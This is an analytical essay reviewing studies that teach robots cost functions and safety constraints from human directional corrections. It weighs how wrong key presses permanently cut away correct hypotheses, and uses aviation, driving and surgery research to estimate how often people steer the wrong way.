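In the pendulum simulation, a program gave the corrections instead of a person. At each time step when the true safety margin was below 0.25, the program had a 30% chance of giving one. Xie and colleagues also added a little random noise to the pendulum's angle and speed.

Over 50 runs, the learner needed 11.76 ± 2.14 corrections to bring its weights within 0.02 of the true weights. A rival method, gradient matching, needed 240.38 ± 120.70. That method treats each correction, including its size, as an exact measurement of how B changes, and adjusts the weights to fit.

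Some of this twentyfold difference probably comes from how the rival was set up. Xie and colleagues trained it with Adam, a common optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. They set the learning rate to 0.02. If the rival also started at −2 and made one update per correction, its speed weight needed roughly 150 updates to move from −2 to 1. Even its best run took more than 160 corrections. A higher learning rate, or several updates per correction, might have narrowed the gap considerably.

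Another comparison varied the true margin at which the program began correcting, between 0.1 and 0.9, and the cutting method found the right weights each time. A method adapted from learning with stop signals made errors when corrections came early, because it treats any intervention as a sign that danger is close. The cutting method assumes only that the plan was still safe when it was corrected, which is also true when corrections come early.

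Xie and colleagues also tested whether the centre of the ellipsoid is worth computing. When the learner instead picked its guess at random from the hypothesis space, it needed 11.88 ± 3.50 corrections, almost the same average as with the centre but with a wider spread. Random picking was also about 25% slower to compute. With only two weights, then, the learner needs few corrections mostly because each one cuts the hypothesis space, rather than because the guess is carefully chosen.

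As in the test of γ, the program computed every correction from the true constraint, so these results show only that the algorithm works when every correction is right. The simulations by Jin and colleagues have the same limitation, because their corrections came from the true cost function.

### A wrong cut is permanent

Suppose the pendulum's teacher had asked for more torque instead of less. The cut would pass through the same guess at the same angle, but the learner would keep the other side, where θ₁ − 2θ₂ is at least 2. The true weights give −1.4, so the learner would discard them. All the remaining candidates would have a speed weight of zero or less, which scores extra speed as harmless or even helpful. The closest one would be about 1.5 away from the true weights, or 76 times the tolerance Xie and colleagues used.

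Later corrections can't undo a wrong cut, because the hypothesis space never grows. If they are all valid, they push the remaining candidates up against the cut, since the true weights lie on the other side. The method's test for misspecification checks for guesses near the boundary of the original box, so it can miss a guess that is stuck against a cut in the interior.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove the equivalent result for preferences, where a person picks the better of two motions. One false answer removes the true reward function from every later hypothesis space. They write that earlier cutting methods, including those for directional corrections, did not address erroneous feedback, and they propose a more cautious cut.

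The harm from a wrong correction depends on when it comes. The current guess always survives the cut because it lies on the boundary, so immediately after a wrong correction, the best remaining candidate is no farther from the truth than the guess was. A mistake therefore does little harm when the guess is already close. For the pendulum, the first guess is almost 4 away from the true weights, so a mistake at the start can rule out every candidate near them. The start is also when the person has had the least practice with the controls.

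A wrong correction doesn't always make a lesson fail. If the person would accept a wide range of constraints, the bad cut may remove only some of them. With 20 loosely determined weights, many other acceptable ways to fly may remain. Still, Xie and colleagues name wrong cuts as the main reason lessons failed in their user studies.

If each correction is valid 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 corrections in a lesson are valid and the mathematical guarantee applies. This is different from the chance that the lesson succeeds. For a lesson of 25 corrections, the chance that all are valid falls to 28%, or is 78% if each correction is valid 99% of the time. To have a 90% chance of making 16 valid corrections in a row, a person would need to be right about 99.3% of the time.

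These calculations assume that mistakes are independent. Real mistakes probably cluster, because some people confuse the controls more than others and some camera views are more misleading. If the overall error rate stays the same, clustering concentrates the mistakes in fewer lessons, so more lessons have none.

Averaging could help with isolated slips. If the learner held the plan still, it could collect three presses from one pair of opposite keys and follow the majority. When each press is valid 95% of the time, the majority is valid about 99.3% of the time, and the chance of 16 valid cuts rises from 44% to 89%. This would take 48 key presses instead of 16. If a player consistently misjudges which way is safer, more presses make the majority more likely to be wrong.

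## What two user studies did and found

In the simulations, a program gave every correction, and none were wrong. Jin et al. and Xie et al. also tested their methods on a total of 32 people. These participants succeeded in 84% to 98% of their lessons with directional corrections. Neither group counted how many of those corrections were valid, so the success rates are weaker evidence for the direction assumption than they seem.

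### The same players with two learners

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering, 16 men and one woman, aged 20 to 37. Five had no background in robotics or a related field, and none had played the games before.

In one game, a two-jointed robot arm has to swing up from the bottom of the screen to a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to fly through a gate and land on the far side. The learner has no information about the obstacle or the gate. It has to find weights for a cost function, five for the arm and seven for the quadrotor, so that the motion with the lowest cost avoids the obstacle or passes through the gate. The player presses keys while the robot moves. The learner then updates the weights, and the robot starts over.

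Everyone played both games with two learners, the cutting method and the older method for magnitude corrections. The program measured the size of a keyboard correction by timing how long the player held the key down.

After one practice round, each person played five rounds of each game with each learner. The order of games and learners varied between participants, who didn't know which learner they were teaching. A round failed if the robot hadn't completed the task after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

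| Game | Learner | Success rate | Corrections per successful round | Failed rounds before steady success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Directional | 97.65% ± 6.64% | 3.66 ± 2.29 | 0 |
| Arm | Magnitude | 80.00% ± 31.62% | 11.21 ± 3.62 | 0.82 ± 1.42 |
| Quadrotor | Directional | 94% ± 12.8% | 3.27 ± 1.88 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | Magnitude | 82% ± 20.9% | 12.20 ± 2.02 | 0.24 ± 0.56 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across participants. With 17 people playing five rounds each, 97.65% is 83 of 85 rounds, and the small spread means the two failures came from different people. The magnitude learner's 80% is 68 of 85 rounds, and its spread is so wide that at least one person must have failed four or more of their five rounds.

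Jin and colleagues report p-values of about 0.03 for both differences in success rate, meaning chance alone would produce gaps this large about 3% of the time. For the quadrotor, however, the test they appear to have used gives a p-value just above 0.05 when applied to the published averages and spreads. The differences in the number of corrections are far too large to be due to chance. In a survey afterwards, ten of the 17 participants said the robot with the directional learner seemed much "smarter".

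Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to novices finding it easier to give a valid direction than a valid size. That is plausible, but the two methods differed in their learning rule as well as in whether they used size. In the pendulum simulation, where every correction pointed in a valid direction, the cutting method also needed fewer corrections than the magnitude method. The learning rule could therefore explain at least some of the difference in the games. Holding a key down is also an awkward way to indicate how hard to push, and people might do better with a joystick or by moving the arm by hand.

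### What one player's key presses reveal

Jin and colleagues published the complete record of one quadrotor round. During the first flight the player pressed "up" twice, and the learner averaged the two presses into one correction. During the second flight the player pressed "down". The player pressed the same tilt key once in each of the third and fourth flights, and the fifth flight succeeded.

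The "down" press that followed the "up" presses may have corrected an overshoot by the learner rather than a mistake by the player. Two of the learner's seven weights together set a preferred height, where the height part of the cost is lowest. The published values put this height at 0 metres on the first flight, about 4 metres after the "up" presses, about 1.8 metres after the "down" press and about 2 metres on the successful flight. If the player wanted a height near 2 metres all along, both corrections were valid and the learner had overshot, because after each cut it moves to the centre of the remaining hypotheses, however small a change the player wanted.

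This reading is partly circular because the rule used to judge the key presses was learned from those same presses. If a player pressed the wrong key early on, that press would also have shaped the final weights. A better test would compare each press with a standard that doesn't depend on the training, such as the position of the gate.

The one test on real hardware went similarly. A novice who was not an author taught a small Parrot Mambo quadrotor to fly through a real gate, after succeeding at the simulated game. On the first flight the quadrotor passed to the right of the gate, and the user pressed a tilt key. On the second it flew too low, and the user pressed "up". On the third it headed for the left pillar, and the user pressed the opposite tilt key. An automatic collision stop halted the quadrotor, but only after the press had registered. The fourth flight succeeded.

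The lesson took three corrections, and again two of them pointed in opposite directions. The test shows that the method can work outside a simulation, but one user and one lesson are too few to show how often it does. On the third flight, the collision stop, rather than the correction, prevented the crash. Jin and colleagues write in their appendix that people can usually act before such a stop, but they give no count.

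### Learning a safety constraint from 15 people

Xie and colleagues recruited 15 Arizona State University students, 13 men and two women, ranging from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. All were new to the study and had two chances to practise before it began. Each then gave ten lessons in the drone game and ten in a game with a simulated robot arm, for a total of 150 lessons per game.

In the arm game, the gripper has to pass through a narrow slot between two bars on its way to one of three targets. It fits through the slot only at a suitable height and tilt, so two keys raise and lower it and two others rotate it. The game ignores collisions between the slot and the rest of the arm.

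A drone lesson succeeded when the drone flew through the gate and reached its target six times in a row without a collision. This standard is stricter than the earlier study's, where a single good flight ended the round, but it still leaves some room for luck. If the game draws each of the three targets independently and with equal probability, about a quarter of six-flight runs will miss at least one target. An arm lesson succeeded when the gripper reached different targets without hitting the slot, but the paper doesn't state how many times it had to do so. In both games, a lesson failed if it took more than 25 corrections or if the participant gave up because the robot seemed impossible to correct.

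The same 15 people also taught a real Franka arm, a research robot with seven joints, to pour water while moving. The arm carried a watering pot just under 90 centimetres from one side of a small sink to the other. It had no exact information about the sink's position or size. The participants moved the arm by hand instead of pressing keys, and it went slack when they touched it. The learner used the direction in which the gripper had moved and turned.

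The pot's nozzle stayed sealed during these lessons. Once a participant was happy with the motion, the researchers switched to an open nozzle and repeated it with water. The lesson counted as a success if more than 50 grams ended up in the sink. Each participant gave five lessons of up to 15 corrections.

| Test | Lessons | Success rate | Corrections per successful lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 150 | 89.3% ± 7.7% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
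| Arm game | 150 | 89.3% ± 11.2% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real pouring | 75 | 84.0% ± 16.7% | 6.88 ± 3.26 |

The pouring test has a weakness as a measure of safety because its criterion counts the water that lands in the sink and ignores any that misses it. Xie and colleagues chose the task because a spill could be dangerous if the liquid were corrosive or toxic. Yet a lesson could pass with 60 grams in the sink and another 60 on the table, as long as the participant had approved the motion beforehand.

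The success rate was lower with the real arm, at 63 out of 75 compared with 134 out of 150, but differences of that size often arise by chance. Xie and colleagues suggest two sensible reasons that could also explain the gap. Most participants had never handled a robot and may have been timid about pushing one, and the recorded corrections were noisy and possibly delayed. The drop from about 16 corrections to 7 is much clearer. Xie and colleagues attribute it to a more forgiving task and to people's better view of a robot standing in front of them.

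The spread in the drone game is also odd. A successful lesson can't have more than 25 corrections, so an average of 15.7 with a standard deviation of 10.6 is possible only if most lessons ended either after a handful of corrections or close to the limit. Xie and colleagues attribute the variation to the drone's longer flights, which give people more freedom in when and where to correct. Two kinds of lesson would fit the numbers better. Some players may have found a working rule almost immediately, while others used most of their 25 corrections recovering from a bad start.

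### Why lessons failed

Xie and colleagues write that failed lessons in the drone game usually involved too many wrong corrections. In one example, the user made a false "up" correction at the beginning and could not fix the drone's motion afterwards.

The word "up" is ambiguous, since Shift raises the drone while the up arrow sends it forward. If the player pressed Shift, that would explain why the lesson failed. Most of the useful corrections lower the drone, and the cut from pressing Shift would have permanently removed many of the rules that keep it below the top bar.

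The paper doesn't report how many of the 16 failed drone lessons followed this pattern, how the researchers decided that a correction was wrong, or how many wrong corrections players made in the successful lessons. Without that last count, it is hard to tell whether wrong corrections caused the failures, because successful players may have made nearly as many at moments when they did less harm.

Almost anyone in the drone study could fail a lesson now and then, and the failures didn't come from a few participants who never understood the controls. This can be worked out from the published average and standard deviation. Each of the 15 people gave ten lessons, so an individual success rate can only be a multiple of 10%. An average of 89.3% and a standard deviation of 7.7% are then possible only if 11 or 12 people failed at least once and nobody failed more than three times. If everyone had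 the same 10.7% risk of failing each lesson, about ten people would be expected to fail at least once, which is close to the actual number.

The earlier study supports the same conclusion. With the directional learner, no participant failed a round before they began winning consistently, so the two failures in the arm game and roughly five in the quadrotor game must have come after the player had won a round. These failures look more like occasional slips than a lack of practice, although Jin and colleagues don't discuss what went wrong.

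### Why a success rate is not a count of valid corrections

A lesson's success depends on the person, the keys and camera views, the learning algorithm, the controller and the difficulty of the task. Jin and colleagues showed this most clearly. Success rose from 80% to almost 98% when they replaced one learning algorithm with another, although participants pressed the same keys to correct the same arm and presumably had the same sense of direction.

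How much we can infer about people from a success rate depends on how many mistakes the learner can tolerate. Suppose every lesson lasts 16 corrections, mistakes are independent, and a lesson fails only when the number of wrong corrections exceeds some limit. Each row of the table then gives a success rate of about 89%.

| Wrong corrections a lesson can survive | Share of corrections that are valid |
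|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 50% |

In the last row, people do no better than random key presses. A learner that makes permanent cuts is unlikely to succeed when ten of 16 corrections are wrong. But neither paper measured how many wrong corrections its learner can tolerate, so the result from the drone game is consistent with a wide range of human accuracy.

Besides choosing directions, people decide when to step in, and they stop once the robot is doing well. Someone who pressed keys at random but recognised a good flight could still succeed by trial and error. For example, if each correction had an independent 8.6% chance of producing a workable rule, 89% of lessons would succeed within 25 corrections. Real corrections aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a comparison with random key presses matters.

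Neither study made that comparison. Xie and colleagues' user studies had no comparison group, and Jin and colleagues compared two learners, not two sources of directions. Neither study tested reversed corrections, in which the learner receives "down" whenever the player presses "up". The appendices contain proofs, key tables and settings, but no tally of valid corrections.

Neither paper counts collisions during learning. This is a serious omission for a method meant to teach safety, because the success rate would be the same whether the robot crashed many times while learning or not at all. In the games of Jin and colleagues, the robot usually failed several times before it succeeded, and some of those attempts presumably ended with the robot hitting the obstacle or the gate. Xie and colleagues don't report how often players used the emergency stop.

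We can reasonably infer from the success rates that participants were right more often than not. In the earlier study, the cutting method reached a good rule in three or four corrections, and it would have had great difficulty doing so if people had mostly pressed the wrong keys. But we can't tell from the success rates whether participants were right 75% or 99% of the time, and the mathematical guarantee needs a figure near the top of that range.

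### How to test the assumption directly

In a simulated game, the researchers know exactly where the gate is, even though the learner doesn't. They can therefore check whether each correction moved the drone's plan away from the frame. Suppose the plan crosses the plane of the gate at height z and sideways position y, and the drone has radius r. The clearance d is then

$$d = \min(z_{max} - z,\; z - z_{min},\; y_{max} - y,\; y - y_{min}) - r$$

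where the maximum and minimum values mark the edges of the opening. Clearance is positive when the drone fits through and negative when it hits the frame or misses the opening.

To score a key press, the researcher adds a small amount of that correction to the first action in the plan, leaves the other actions unchanged and simulates the flight again. The press pointed toward safety if the clearance, d, went up. Suppose the opening is 2 metres wide and runs from 3 to 5 metres above the ground, the drone's radius is 0.2 metres, and the plan crosses at a height of 4.6 metres, halfway between the sides. The top bar is the nearest edge, 0.4 metres from the drone's centre, so the clearance is 0.2 metres. If a tap on Ctrl lowers the crossing point by 5 centimetres, the clearance rises to 0.25 metres. If a tap on Shift raises the crossing point by the same amount, the clearance falls to 0.15 metres.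 A small sideways move leaves the clearance at 0.2 metres because the top bar is still the nearest edge.

Such ties need their own category, because counting them as correct would overstate the players' accuracy and counting them as wrong would penalise someone who was sensibly lining the drone up with the middle of the gate. The researcher also has to decide in advance how to classify a plan that ends before the gate, and whether flying over the top of the frame counts as unsafe or only as missing the target. Once the drone is above the frame, pressing "up" takes it farther from a collision but also farther from the opening.

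This test measures only safety. The researcher also knows the task cost and γ, so they could use the same records to compute a score under the formal version of the assumption.

A random control would be easy to add. Whenever the player presses a key, the program could send the learner a random key instead. The player would still decide when to intervene and when to stop, so the difference in success between these lessons and normal ones would show how much the directions themselves contribute. Reversing the keys would provide a second check, because a learner that depends on valid directions should do even worse with reversed keys than with random ones.

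This needs little new equipment. The code Jin released for the earlier games, *Learning from Directional Corrections*, already prints each key press and its time step. The controller computes its plan from the starting state and the current weights, so anyone who saves both with the key press can reconstruct the plan the player was correcting.

The studies also produced many corrections to score. Multiplying the number of successful lessons by the average number of corrections per lesson gives roughly 2,100 corrections in the drone game of Xie and colleagues and 2,200 in their arm game. Players in the earlier study gave around 560 corrections to the directional learner and 1,600 to the magnitude learner, and those 1,600 had directions too. If the logs still exist, someone could run the test without recruiting new participants. The estimate would be less precise than these totals suggest,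 because the corrections come from only 32 people, nearly all of them young male students or engineers.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scored human advice this way in a simpler setting, Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Some participants told the car what to do, and others judged what it had just done. The researchers counted advice as accurate if it was the best available for the car's state at that moment, so they could report accuracy separately from how well the car learned.

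They also noted that by the time a person has decided what to advise and pressed the key, the car may have moved to another state. This delay matters little in Mountain Car, because neighbouring states usually have the same best action. It matters more for a drone near a gate, where the right direction can change within a fraction of a second. A direct test should therefore score each press against both the plan on screen shortly before it and the plan at the moment it registered.

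No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run such a test on directional corrections, and no independent group appears to have repeated either user study.

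## How often people steer the wrong way, and why

Aviation and road-safety researchers have measured how often people steer the wrong way, using experiments in which one direction is correct by design and equipment records each person's first control movement. Unlike someone teaching a drone, the participants usually steer the machine instead of correcting its plan, and they often have to respond at once. Error rates range from zero to more than 60% depending on the conditions, so no single figure applies to directional corrections. The experiments are more useful for learning which conditions lead people to make these errors.

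### Levelling the wings

In cloud or at night, pilots read their bank angle from the attitude indicator, an instrument with a fixed aircraft symbol in front of a moving horizon line. When the aircraft banks to the right, the line slopes down to the left, as the real horizon would through the windscreen. A pilot who mistakes the moving line for the wings sees a left bank, rolls right to correct it, and makes the real bank steeper. Aviation researchers call this a roll reversal error.

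van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020), in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator that can tilt. The pilots worked on a tablet while the autopilot flew. The researchers blacked out the windows and the instrument for about half a minute, then brought the instrument back showing a 30-degree bank. The pilots had to roll level immediately. Moving the control column more than one degree the wrong way counted as an error.

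In some runs the simulator tilted beforehand to produce an illusion called the leans. The inner ear doesn't register a very slow roll, so an aircraft can drift into a bank while the pilot still feels level. A brisk roll partway back to level then feels like a bank to the other side. The pilots in these runs felt a bank in one direction while the instrument showed a bank in the other.

Landman, Davies and colleagues had tried this a year earlier in a real propeller aircraft with 40 non-pilots (*In-flight Spatial Disorientation Induces Roll Reversal Errors when Using the Attitude Indicator*, 2019). The participants wore a blindfold while an experimenter flew the manoeuvre, then took it off and levelled the wings using the attitude indicator. Van Droogenbroeck, Landman and colleagues gave airline pilots 96 short simulator runs each, half with misleading motion, and got usable data from 23 pilots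 (*Improving Bank Angle Representation of the Attitude Indicator*, 2025).

| People | Motion felt before the instrument appeared | Wrong first inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 non-pilots, real aircraft | Matching the instrument | 5% |
| 40 non-pilots, real aircraft | Too slow to notice | 23% |
| 40 non-pilots, real aircraft | Misleading | 58% |
| 18 airline pilots, simulator | None | 6.9% |
| 18 airline pilots, simulator | Misleading | 19.4% |
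| 23 airline pilots, simulator | Matching the instrument | 0% for the median pilot |
| 23 airline pilots, simulator | Misleading | 4.2% for the median pilot |

When the motion was misleading, the non-pilots steered the right way 42% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample of 40. The instrument in front of them showed the correct answer throughout, but many seem to have acted before reading it, since their wrong inputs began 0.39 seconds after the blindfold came off and their right ones after 0.67 seconds.

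Another condition supports this. The instrument showed the wings already level, so the right response was to do nothing, yet 63% of the non-pilots moved the stick, always against the bank they thought they had felt. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that every practice run had called for an input, so some participants may have assumed they always had to give one. The airline pilots made no errors in the simulator version of this condition. They evidently looked at the instrument, and their errors in other conditions came from misreading it when they expected a bank in the opposite direction.

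A wrong expectation can make people steer the wrong way even without a false bodily cue. In *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots*, van den Hoed and colleagues tested 20 people in a simulator that doesn't move. The participants flew by the outside view until it disappeared, so they expected a particular bank angle. If the instrument then showed a bank to the other side, they rolled the wrong way 75% of the time. Someone teaching a robot can form a similar expectation. If a drone has clipped the top of the gate on three flights, its teacher may press Ctrl to lower it on the fourth without noticing that the plan now runs too low.

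Practice quickly reduced the errors. On their first misleading run, 7 of the 18 pilots rolled the wrong way, and on their fourth, none did. In the 2025 experiment, 12 of the 23 pilots made an error on the first misleading run, but the median pilot made only about two errors across all 48 misleading runs, and six pilots made none. Some of this improvement must come from learning to ignore the motion, which was misleading as often as it was helpful in the 2025 experiment.

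General flying experience helped much less than a few tries at this particular problem. Pilots with more than 10,000 flight hours made errors in 20.0% of the misleading runs, compared with 18.8% for those with fewer than 5,000. Mistakes also do the most harm at the start of a lesson if the learner makes permanent cuts.

People usually notice such errors and reverse them. The non-pilots' wrong inputs under misleading motion lasted 0.9 seconds on average, and the airline pilots' errors added less than four degrees to the bank angle. But pilots don't always recover. Landman and colleagues describe Flash Airlines flight 604, which crashed shortly after taking off at night. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft had drifted into a right turn, and the captain, who sounded surprised, rolled it further to the right.

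These rates probably overstate how often a person correcting a robot would go wrong, because the researchers asked for an instant response and participants could not decline to act when in doubt. The rates are still high for a learner that cannot tolerate mistakes. If 6.9% of a player's corrections were wrong, the pilots' error rate with no motion, about a third of 16-correction lessons would be free of mistakes. At 19.4%, about 3% would be.

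### Drivers who start one way and finish the other

Steering a car is more familiar than reading an attitude indicator, and drivers usually steer the right way when they know in advance what to do. Schneider and Huestegge (2019), in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, put 20 drivers in the middle lane of a simulated road. A yellow square or diamond appeared in the lane to the left or right, 1.6 seconds ahead. In one block the drivers had to steer away from every shape, and in another toward every shape. They first turned the wheel the wrong way in 10 of 200 trials (5%) when avoiding and in 3 of 200 (1.5%) when approaching.

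The last block mixed the two tasks, so that a square might mean "steer toward" and a diamond "steer away". The drivers' first movement was wrong in 110 of 240 trials, or 46%. They reversed most of these errors about a quarter of a second later, and ultimately failed to steer the right way in only 4% of the approach trials and 7% of the avoidance trials. Wrong starts seemed no faster or slower than right ones, though there were too few trials to be sure. The drivers probably started to turn before they had identified the shape.

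The drone game also mixes approach and avoidance, because the ball and the opening that the player wants the drone to reach lie in roughly the same direction as the bars it should avoid. Players have longer than 1.6 seconds, so 46% is a poor guide to their error rate. The gap between the first movement and the final one is more useful, because a learner that makes a cut as soon as someone presses a key records the first movement, and pressing the opposite key a moment later doesn't undo the cut.

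A person also needs a good direction to choose. In *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), 64 drivers each met one oncoming car that unexpectedly entered their path. When one side offered a clear escape, 19 of 21 drivers avoided a collision in one version of the scenario and 20 of 21 in another. When neither side did, 3 of 22 avoided it. The three groups were presumably about equally skilled, so the difference came from the situation.

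Johnson and colleagues also warn against judging evasive manoeuvres in hindsight, because an analyst knows where the other car went but the driver had to guess. Similarly, scoring corrections against a gate's true position can mark a key press as wrong even though it was sensible given what the player could see. That matters for judging the player, but the learner discards the same candidates whether a wrong press was careless or unlucky.

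People who take over from a machine have to find the right direction after a period of only watching. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, simulated an automated car that began to drift off a bend without any alarm, so drivers had to notice the drift and take over. They left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). This figure would miss a brief turn the wrong way, but drivers can't often have steered into the drift for long. The task suits them because they can see which way the car is going and have practised steering back into lane.

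The habit of keeping a car in its lane can also work against safety. Hesse, Schieben and colleagues, in *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, tested cars that swerve automatically when an obstacle is too close for braking. On a test track, 15 drivers could override the swerve by holding the wheel or turning it back. All 15 hit the obstacle, as did all 15 drivers who had no help. For another 15, the car ignored the steering wheel for half a second, and 14 of them missed the obstacle.

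The researchers then triggered the swerve at a lower speed with nothing in the way. All 15 drivers who could override the swerve stayed in their lane, while the 15 who couldn't all left theirs. Resisting the swerve was therefore right when the alarm was false but wrong when there was an obstacle. In a simulator with a stronger push on the wheel, 12 of 30 drivers let the car swerve far enough to miss the obstacle, while all ten unaided drivers hit it.

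*Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention* helps explain why drivers resist automatic steering. Most of the 40 drivers in its simulator gripped the wheel hard or steered back, and very few realised afterwards that the system had acted. When told to hold the wheel loosely, far fewer gripped it hard the next time. Their force on the wheel looks more like a reflex against an unexpected movement than a judgement about which side was safe. A learner that treated this force as a correction would receive the same direction whether or not the driver was in danger.

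Supervisors who expect the machine to act may respond differently. *Human Factors of Driving Automation* describes a test-track study in which 36 people sat in a car that braked or steered around a box in its lane. The car appeared to drive itself, but an experimenter controlled it. The participants generally looked at the box and let the car act, and those who intervened did so safely. Someone watching a robot carry out a plan is in a situation more like theirs than like that of a driver whose steering wheel suddenly turns.

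### Reversed controls and reversed views

Someone can know which way the machine should go and still press the wrong control. *Identification and Characterization of Pedal Misapplication Crashes Using National and State Datasets* defines pedal misapplication as pressing one pedal while intending to press another. A driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake has the right intention but gives nearly the opposite input. The 2026 review *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* similarly defines the roll reversal error as steering opposite to the pilot's intent. A learner receives only the input, so it can't distinguish such a slip from a person's mistaken belief about what is safe.

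Pedal errors also show how hard it is to count wrong inputs. Crash databases have no entry for them, so researchers used to search written accounts of crashes for keywords, and estimated that pedal misapplication occurred in 0.20% of crashes. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* used the data that cars store just before a crash and, after weighting the sample, found signs of it in 4.6% of events, 23 times the keyword estimate. Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, write that pedal errors are undercounted because drivers are reluctant to admit them and because some drivers correct them before hitting anything.

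Both percentages describe only journeys that ended in a crash, so neither measures how often a press is wrong. Xie and colleagues likewise describe wrong corrections only from drone lessons that failed.

In keyhole surgery, the instruments pivot at the small openings where they enter the skin, so the tip moves left when the surgeon's hand moves right. Surgeons call this the fulcrum effect. The 2024 review *Sensorimotor Challenges in Minimally Invasive Surgery* reports that novices made more correct incisions when researchers flipped the video image to cancel the reversal. Experienced surgeons did better with the ordinary view, because their skill was specific to the reversed controls.

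The benefit to novices is also uncertain. In *Camera realignment imposes a cost on laparoscopic performance*, realigning the camera slowed experts and non-experts to a similar degree and made the non-experts' movements jerkier. These experiments measured cuts, speed and smoothness, not how often people moved the wrong way, but they do suggest that no single set of keys will feel natural to everybody. Someone who has flown other drones or played other games may have habits that conflict with the new controls. In the drone game, a player used to different keys might press the up arrow to gain height, although it means "forward".

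The viewpoint can reverse directions even if the controls are simple. *Why axis inversion?* (2025) describes two surgeons working on opposite sides of a patient with a single camera. The picture is oriented for one of them, so the other has to work with left and right, and up and down, reversed. When a drone turns to face its pilot, its left becomes the pilot's right, but up and down stay the same.

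A smaller rotation does less harm, and its effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a person means to give only valid corrections, spread evenly over the valid half of all directions in a plane. A camera rotated by an angle θ, which the person fails to allow for, turns every correction by the same angle. The share that remains valid is

$$\text{share valid} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}$$

for any rotation up to 180 degrees. With the camera 30 degrees out, 83% of the corrections are still valid. At 90 degrees the person does no better than chance, and at 180 degrees every correction is wrong. Real people notice large rotations and adjust, at least in part, so the formula describes someone who has not yet done so.

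### When the intuitive push is the dangerous one

A person can read the situation correctly, press the intended key and still steer the wrong way, because some machines respond counterintuitively. The best-known case is an aircraft in a stall. A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, up to a limit that is often around 15 degrees. Beyond that, the airflow breaks away from the upper surface and the lift drops. The aircraft sinks, and the natural reaction is to pull the nose up, which makes the angle steeper and prolongs the stall. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. The pilot flying Air France flight 447 mostly held the nose up as the stalled aircraft fell into the Atlantic in 2009.

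Motorcyclists face a milder version of this problem on every bend. At speeds much above walking pace, a rider who wants to go left first turns the handlebars slightly to the right. The wheels move right, which makes the motorcycle lean and then turn left. A rider who wants to avoid a pothole on the right therefore starts by steering toward it. Most riders do this without knowing it, but someone correcting a self-riding motorcycle by keyboard would very likely press the left key instead.

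Balancing a broom upright on an open hand shows the general pattern. To carry the broom to the right, the hand first has to move a little to the left, so that the broom tips to the right and the hand can follow it. Control engineers call a system non-minimum-phase if it responds to a command by first moving briefly in the opposite direction. Many aircraft do this when they start to climb. To raise the nose, the pilot deflects a surface on the tail that pushes the tail down, which briefly reduces the aircraft's total lift, so it sinks slightly before it climbs.

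The direction assumption depends on effects of this kind, because its formula judges a correction by what it does to the whole plan. Suppose that a small "climb" correction changes an aircraft's height, in metres, by

$$\Delta z(t) = 4t^2 - 2t$$

where t is the time in seconds since the correction. The aircraft sinks at first, is back at its original height after half a second and then rises. If it will pass over an obstacle in one second, the correction adds 2 metres of clearance. If it will pass over the obstacle in a quarter of a second, the correction takes away 25 centimetres. The same key is right in one case and wrong in the other, although the aircraft is too low in both.

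Someone who looks only at the next instant would get the first case wrong. They might see the aircraft dip, conclude that "climb" was a mistake, and press the opposite key. Someone who thinks only about where the aircraft will end up would get the second case wrong. To give a valid correction, a person needs a rough sense of how the machine responds over the time that matters.

Drivers make a related error with moving obstacles. Studies that Schneider and Huestegge review found that drivers who swerve tend to go the way the obstacle is moving. If a pedestrian is crossing from left to right and is still on the left of the lane, swerving right increases the distance at first, but a second later the pedestrian may be in the car's path. It is often safer to steer toward where the pedestrian is now and pass behind them, though this feels wrong to the driver.

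A learner's plan can be too short to include the reversal. If a controller plans 0.3 seconds ahead, the formula scores every "climb" correction in the example above as wrong, because the aircraft is still below its original height when the plan ends. The correction may still be good advice from a person who is looking further ahead. The two-second plans in the arm game of Xie and colleagues leave more time for a reversal, but the designer still has to make sure that the plan lasts longer than any initial movement in the wrong direction.

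How much of this burden falls on the person depends on what the correction refers to. Xie and colleagues treat a keyboard tap as a change to the machine's actions. If a tap instead meant "I want the path to be higher", the controller could use its own model of the machine to find the right actions, including any initial dip. The person would then need to judge only where the path should go. People have little difficulty of this kind when flying through a gate or moving an arm through a slot, so the published success rates, which come from these tasks, would be a poor guide to how well the method works for a machine that has to go left before it can go right.

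### Half a second late

A machine keeps moving while a person reacts to it. The drivers in Schneider and Huestegge's simulator took 0.52 to 0.56 seconds to begin turning the wheel. This delay hardly matters if the machine moves slowly, but if it swings back and forth, a person can choose the right direction for what they saw and still be pushing the wrong way by the time they act.

Take a load hanging from a crane that swings from side to side once every P seconds. An operator always pushes it back toward the centre, based on where it was d seconds ago. Each time the load passes through the centre, the operator goes on reacting to the old side for another d seconds and so pushes the load outward. This happens twice in each full swing, so the push is wrong for 2d out of every P seconds:

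$$\text{share in the right direction} = 1 - \frac{2d}{P} \qquad \text{for } d \le \frac{P}{2}$$

People who have practised with a swinging load learn to push based on where it is about to be. If they can predict its position 0.4 seconds ahead, a 0.5-second delay has the effect of a 0.1-second delay.

| Time for one full swing | Right direction, 0.5 s delay | Right direction, 0.1 s effective delay |
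|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 95% | 99% |
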